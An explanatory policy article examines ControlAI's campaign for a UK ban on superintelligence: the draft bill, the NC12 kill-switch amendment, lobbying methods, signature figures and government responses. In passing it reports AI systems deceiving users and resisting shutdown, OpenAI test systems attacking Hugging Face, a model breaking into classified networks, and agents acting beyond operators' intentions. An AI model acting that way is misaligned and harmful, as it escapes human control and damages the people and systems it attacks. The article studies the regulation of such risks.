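Suppose a London security firm trains an AI agent to find weaknesses in its clients' networks. The agent plans and carries out break-ins by itself, always with the client's permission. It can defeat an ordinary company's defences but not those of the police or the armed forces.

Under the draft, the agent is an AI system but not superintelligence, because it cannot overcome any of the named authorities. It does have a precursor skill, because it can break into networks without human direction. Having that skill is not an offence in itself, but the precautions would restrict training like the firm's, which rewards the agent for successful break-ins.

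The prohibition itself is a larger problem for the firm, because the draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence. The firm is deliberately making its agent better at hacking, so its directors could face life imprisonment. They couldn't defend themselves by saying that the agent protects hospitals and banks. The prohibition would also cover an intelligence agency that trained a similar agent.

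If the firm moved all the work to another country, it would commit no offence. Moving only the computers might not be enough, because the law would still apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. A weather-forecasting model would be legal unless its training also improved one of the listed skills.

So the ban would apply to some systems far weaker than superintelligence. ControlAI could defend this as a safety margin, but an exemption for authorised security testing would remove an obvious drawback.

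### The data-centre kill switch

By early June 2026, Sobel had already proposed a narrower emergency power in NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential computer networks. Computer Weekly called the power a "kill switch".

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let UK ministers make regulations allowing them to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A minister who used the power would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need shutdown equipment and regular drills, and an operator could ask the High Court to cancel some enforcement actions or award compensation. Eleven other MPs sponsored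 the amendment, including Labour and Conservative members and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

The proposed UK kill switch amendment mentions superintelligence only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months, and its shutdown power doesn't depend on the word. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates this when it claims that the text "defines superintelligence" and could become the first law to do so.

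The power is also limited to AI available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel cited OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the kill switch, but OpenAI was still testing the systems that carried out the attack. If a British laboratory had the same accident with an unreleased model, NC12 would probably not apply.

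MPs considered the amendment alongside many others on 16 June, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The Commons did not add it to the bill, and Sobel later urged the Lords to take it up. In October the government proposed a different clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as a broad power to inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish those that refused to cooperate.

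### Can anyone define or detect superintelligence?

In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but accepted that the possibility deserved serious attention.

ControlAI's draft avoids part of this debate by defining superintelligence by whether a system could defeat the state, not by whether it is cleverer than people. But that test may already be hard to apply. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". If a model did that to British intelligence, a prosecutor could argue that it met the definition, even though few people would call Mythos superintelligent in the sense ControlAI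 uses when it warns of extinction.

Miotti replies that violations could be detected because advanced AI needs an industry too large to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Satellites can spot large data centres but can't show what the computers inside are doing, so the bill also relies on supplier records and inspections. Miotti concedes that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. This makes early action more urgent, but it also means the proposed detection system might not last.

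### Would a British ban just move the work?

A company could escape the ban by leaving Britain. Elle Smith, who opposes the government's new clause, argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. If so, a British ban would prevent very little. Smith somewhat understates Britain's role, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move that work.

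ControlAI's supporters accept that a national ban is only a start. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries. Sobel acknowledges that the bill alone may not produce an international agreement. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that Lake wants the government to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

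Miotti says that treaty members could use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. He admits that Washington has little interest in this, but points out that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world has survived those failures, but by ControlAI's own argument it might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence.

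### What would it cost?

Ministers emphasise what Britain could gain from AI. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in a debate published by Westminster Brief, pointed to economic growth and a more efficient public sector. Smith is more worried about access to AI models. She cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those figures concern existing regulation, and a ban with life sentences could make companies more cautious.

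ControlAI answers that specialised AI can provide the benefits without the danger. The LabourList article adds that Britain cannot safely use AI for growth unless it regulates the most advanced systems. But many of today's most useful products are general models, and the same improvement in coding can help a model repair software or attack it. Under the draft, the Home Secretary would have to keep the rules proportionate to the risk. How much benefit would be lost under the ban would depend largely on how the Home Secretary treated abilities that have both useful and dangerous applications.

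### Standards instead of prohibition

Another Westminster Brief record shows that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, prefers to build expertise in the government's AI Security Institute, develop independent checking of AI products and regulate AI where people use it. Browne objects that companies submit to the institute's tests voluntarily. Miotti adds that testing before release and controlling exports cannot keep people in charge of a system much more capable than they are.

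A committee of MPs has offered a stronger alternative. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in the law, including the lack of compulsory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, control over AI used inside companies, and a "power to stop". Compulsory access would answer Browne's objection, but it would answer Miotti's only if tests can reveal a loss of control while there is still time to act. Chris Bloore, a committee member, also sponsored NC12, so an MP can support both stricter standards and an emergency shutdown.

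Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, objects to prohibition for a different reason. A 2025 statement called for a ban until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe. According to Marketing AI Institute, Ball responded by asking how anyone could prove that without building it, and warned that governments would end up running the only permitted laboratory. ControlAI's bill avoids this problem because it provides no way to get permission, but its 2023 proposal would have created the kind of monopoly Ball feared, in the form of the Multinational AGI Consortium.

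Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen would slow development down instead. They told Axios' *First look* (2026) that spreading it over perhaps a decade would give society more time to solve the problems. *A Narrow Path* asked for 20 years for a similar reason. The bill has no end date, so if a future Parliament thought scientists had solved the problem of control, it would have to change the law.

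## How does ControlAI lobby, and what has it achieved?

ControlAI emails lawmakers it has never met, briefs those who agree to a meeting, and asks them to sign its campaign statement. More than 125 British parliamentarians had signed by July 2026. That September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government refused. Parliament now discusses superintelligence far more than it did in 2024, but ControlAI has not yet changed the law.

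### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). The group drafts specific laws against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then tries to inform everyone in the democratic process who could act on them, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and asks each to take a public position. ControlAI thinks no government will accept the downsides of a ban until many people in and around it understand the danger, so it began by spreading awareness.

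ControlAI sends a lawmaker a cold email, then gives a briefing and asks for a signature. It encourages those who sign to speak publicly and act in Parliament, for example by questioning a minister or proposing an amendment. The names are public, so each one makes signing look less risky to the next person.

ControlAI's staff say they held their first briefings in September 2024 and began systematic ones in November, while the group's impact report counts results from December. These dates are compatible if the first few meetings were trials.

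### Inside the briefings

García Martínez, who led the meetings, gives the fullest account of them in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, including 140 first briefings. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. ControlAI spoke to the parliamentarian directly in 126 of the first briefings and met only staff in the other 14.

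Many lawmakers knew little about the subject. They were surprised that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. One stopped García Martínez halfway through their conversation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, ControlAI brought up practical steps earlier.

A lawmaker's party mattered less than García Martínez had expected. It mattered less than whether the lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on a problem that requires international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. ControlAI gave every party the same message. García Martínez also found that lawmakers, who often hear from confident lobbyists, responded well to people who admitted what they did not know.

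The staffers and MPs who first saw the campaign statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily. After that, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

About half of the UK lawmakers ControlAI briefed who were not already supporters signed afterward. That rate is high, but people who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore an email asking for one. Not every signature came from a briefing. By May 2026 ControlAI had held about 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. If half the meetings led to a signature, they account for about 80, so more than a third of the signatories had probably signed by email or made up their minds before the meeting.

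### Voters' emails and online videos

ControlAI's website has a tool that helps people write to their representatives. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported that more than 30,000 people in the UK and the US had used the group's tools to send over 160,000 messages by January 2026. The group had also worked on 14 videos with online video makers whose channels had more than 20 million subscribers in total, though the subscriber count does not show how many people watched the videos.

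In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post comparing the campaign with others, lgonza and a co-author estimated that the more than 10,000 emails sent by people in the UK led directly to only five to ten signatures. The emails may also have helped in other ways, since an MP has more reason to accept a briefing on a subject that constituents have written about.

### Signatures and debates

ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it started counting. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, of whom 93 were from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were from the devolved legislatures. In late July Sobel still gave the figure as "over 125".

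New signatures slowed down. ControlAI gained more than eight a month in its first year, about five a month from December to May, and apparently few after that. The group may have reached most of the people who were easy to persuade, or its staff may have turned to other work, such as the kill-switch amendment that Sobel tabled in March. García Martínez wrote early in 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament.

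On 8 January 2026, in the first of two House of Lords debates that month, a peer asked the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and promote an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These requests matched ControlAI's demands almost exactly. But the peer also described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book about AI, so some of the concern that the campaign made public already existed.

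On 29 January, in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker pointed out that more than 98% of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The speaker also recalled Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in a laboratory. The committee proposed this limit long before anyone could reach it. Supporters of a ban find the example useful because it shows a government acting before the technology exists. The embryo rule was easier to apply, though, because it set a limit in days, and there is no similar measure of superintelligence.

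Ministers did not move towards a ban that winter. On 3 February, Lord Leong listed the government's work with the G7, the G20, the United Nations and other bodies on shared safety standards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Sobel's bill and the government's answer

Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on 8 September 2026. The same day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security.

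Three days later, ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. According to Stan, those who signed included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others, and ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

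The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It also rejected calls for an AI kill switch that week. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, its reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. Critics make the same objection to a national ban.

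The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs first debate whether it should go ahead, was due on Friday 13 November. Private members' bills often get no debate. Those at the top of the list can take up the whole day, and any MP can then postpone the rest by calling "Object". Parallel Parliament (2025) shows MPs doing this to several bills on 4 July 2025. It is unconfirmed whether any MP objected to Sobel's bill. Even without an objection, it had little chance of becoming law without government support.

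The subject returned to the Commons within a week, when Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake secured a debate on 19 November. Davies describes it as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

Meanwhile, the government's position was shifting. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee of MPs that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go.

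On 30 November Burnham called on countries to "draw a line in the sand" and accept that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
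- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also warned that AI able to build its own successors without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point". Some of this is close to ControlAI's argument, and the first principle could justify a ban if nobody can control superintelligence, but Burnham did not propose one. The principles describe how companies should develop powerful AI, whereas ControlAI wants them to stop before they reach superintelligence.

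ControlAI had spent most of its effort on people who do not set government policy. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and some meetings with campaigners go unrecorded. Still, the difference helps explain why the campaign won over so many backbenchers and peers but not the government.

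### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI wants to repeat the British campaign in every G7 country. It has made the most progress in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Parliamentary committees there held hearings on the risks of AI, and Miotti and Leahy gave evidence. So did people from other organisations with similar concerns, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

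By November 2026 ControlAI had reportedly briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers and won public support from more than 40. That is about 30% of those briefed, compared with roughly half in the UK. But the Canadian campaign calls for a prohibition, so its supporters may be making a stronger commitment than those who signed the British statement.

In the US, where Leahy became director in March, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by the spring, with the equivalent of just over one full-time employee. It also had one person in Germany. Both efforts were too new to judge by their results.

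### How does it compare with other campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for their variety of size, method and subject. They looked at how many people each had recruited, how long that took, how many staff it used and what advantages it had at the start. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and that giving it more money would be one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

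Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They took their figures for the campaign from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They disclosed all this and asked readers for criticism. Their connections are a reason to check the comparison closely, and readers can do so using the published figures.

Six of the eight campaigns recruited national lawmakers. The other two were Greenpeace, which collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The yearly averages below are each campaign's total divided by its length in years.

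| Campaign | Lawmakers recruited | Period | Average per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |
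| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK, a charity that lobbies through groups of MPs and peers | 375 | 40 years | 9 |

ControlAI does well in this table, but its rank depends on what is counted. If the campaign started in September 2024 rather than December, its average falls to about 75 signatories a year. A quarter of its signatories sit in the devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. ControlAI had signed up about 46 MPs by May 2026, or 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, and the People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast. Averages also favour young campaigns, because older ones have already recruited the people easiest to persuade.

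ControlAI recruited MPs as quickly as Zero Hour, which is impressive given its weaker starting position. Hardly any politicians had heard of its cause, and it had no contacts in Parliament and only about three people working on it. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. Another campaign, the People's Pledge, had 61% of the public on its side before it launched, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

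The authors' rating of how much ControlAI asked of lawmakers is less convincing. They rated it "high", the top rating, and gave publicly backing specific legislation as an example of a "high" request. But ControlAI's statement does not name a bill, whereas Zero Hour's supporters backed one.

The comparison also lacks a group of lawmakers whom ControlAI did not approach. ControlAI could easily create one, since it cannot meet everyone at once. In a new country, it could choose at random which lawmakers to contact first, then compare their public statements with those of lawmakers it had not yet contacted. This would measure the effect of the lobbying much better than a comparison with campaigns about climate change or Europe.

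Speed also matters only if it helps a campaign achieve its goal. The Big Ask's climate bill was in the government's legislative programme 18 months after the campaign launched, and it became law in 2008. The authors acknowledge that the People's Pledge, too, contributed to a much larger change than ControlAI has achieved so far.

### Supporting regulation and supporting a ban

The campaign statement does not mention a ban, so its 125 signatures do not show support for one. The September letter is better evidence, because more than 70 members of the two Houses, about one in 20, signed it and explicitly backed Sobel's bill.

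That is still a lot of support for a measure that includes life sentences, especially one the government had already rejected. If all 70 had also signed the statement, about three quarters of its 93 Westminster signatories would have gone on to support a ban. The true share may be lower, since people who had never signed the statement could sign the letter. Even so, ControlAI's method of starting with a mild request seems to have worked with many of the statement's signatories.

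### Lobbying or the news?

García Martínez names two outside causes of the campaign's growth. People could see AI improving in everyday life, and its harms were becoming harder to ignore, particularly after new tools let people mass-produce sexualised deepfakes. Some parliamentarians began to ask whether existing law was adequate and wanted to learn more.

ControlAI had its 125 signatures by May 2026. Over the following summer, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute did things that their operators had not intended, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update*. Those incidents came too late to explain the signatures, but they probably helped the letter, which appeared four days after the statement to Parliament. ControlAI's work also helped, because by then it had a bill ready and a list of sympathetic people to ask.

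Parliament's human rights committee reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It wanted a new AI law because existing ones could not deal with the risks, Baig reported on 14 September in The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

Burnham's explanation of the government's shift in November gives little reason to think ControlAI caused it. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister credits the AI Security Institute, AI companies and other national leaders. The institute had just warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and some in the industry had told Burnham that governments needed to intervene. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

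ControlAI has a better claim to some influence over the G20 agenda. In July, Sobel called for AI safety to be part of Britain's presidency. The September letter repeated the request, and Burnham promised that month to put AI at the top of the agenda. But the government was about to chair the G20 and already had a respected AI institute, so it might well have chosen the subject anyway.
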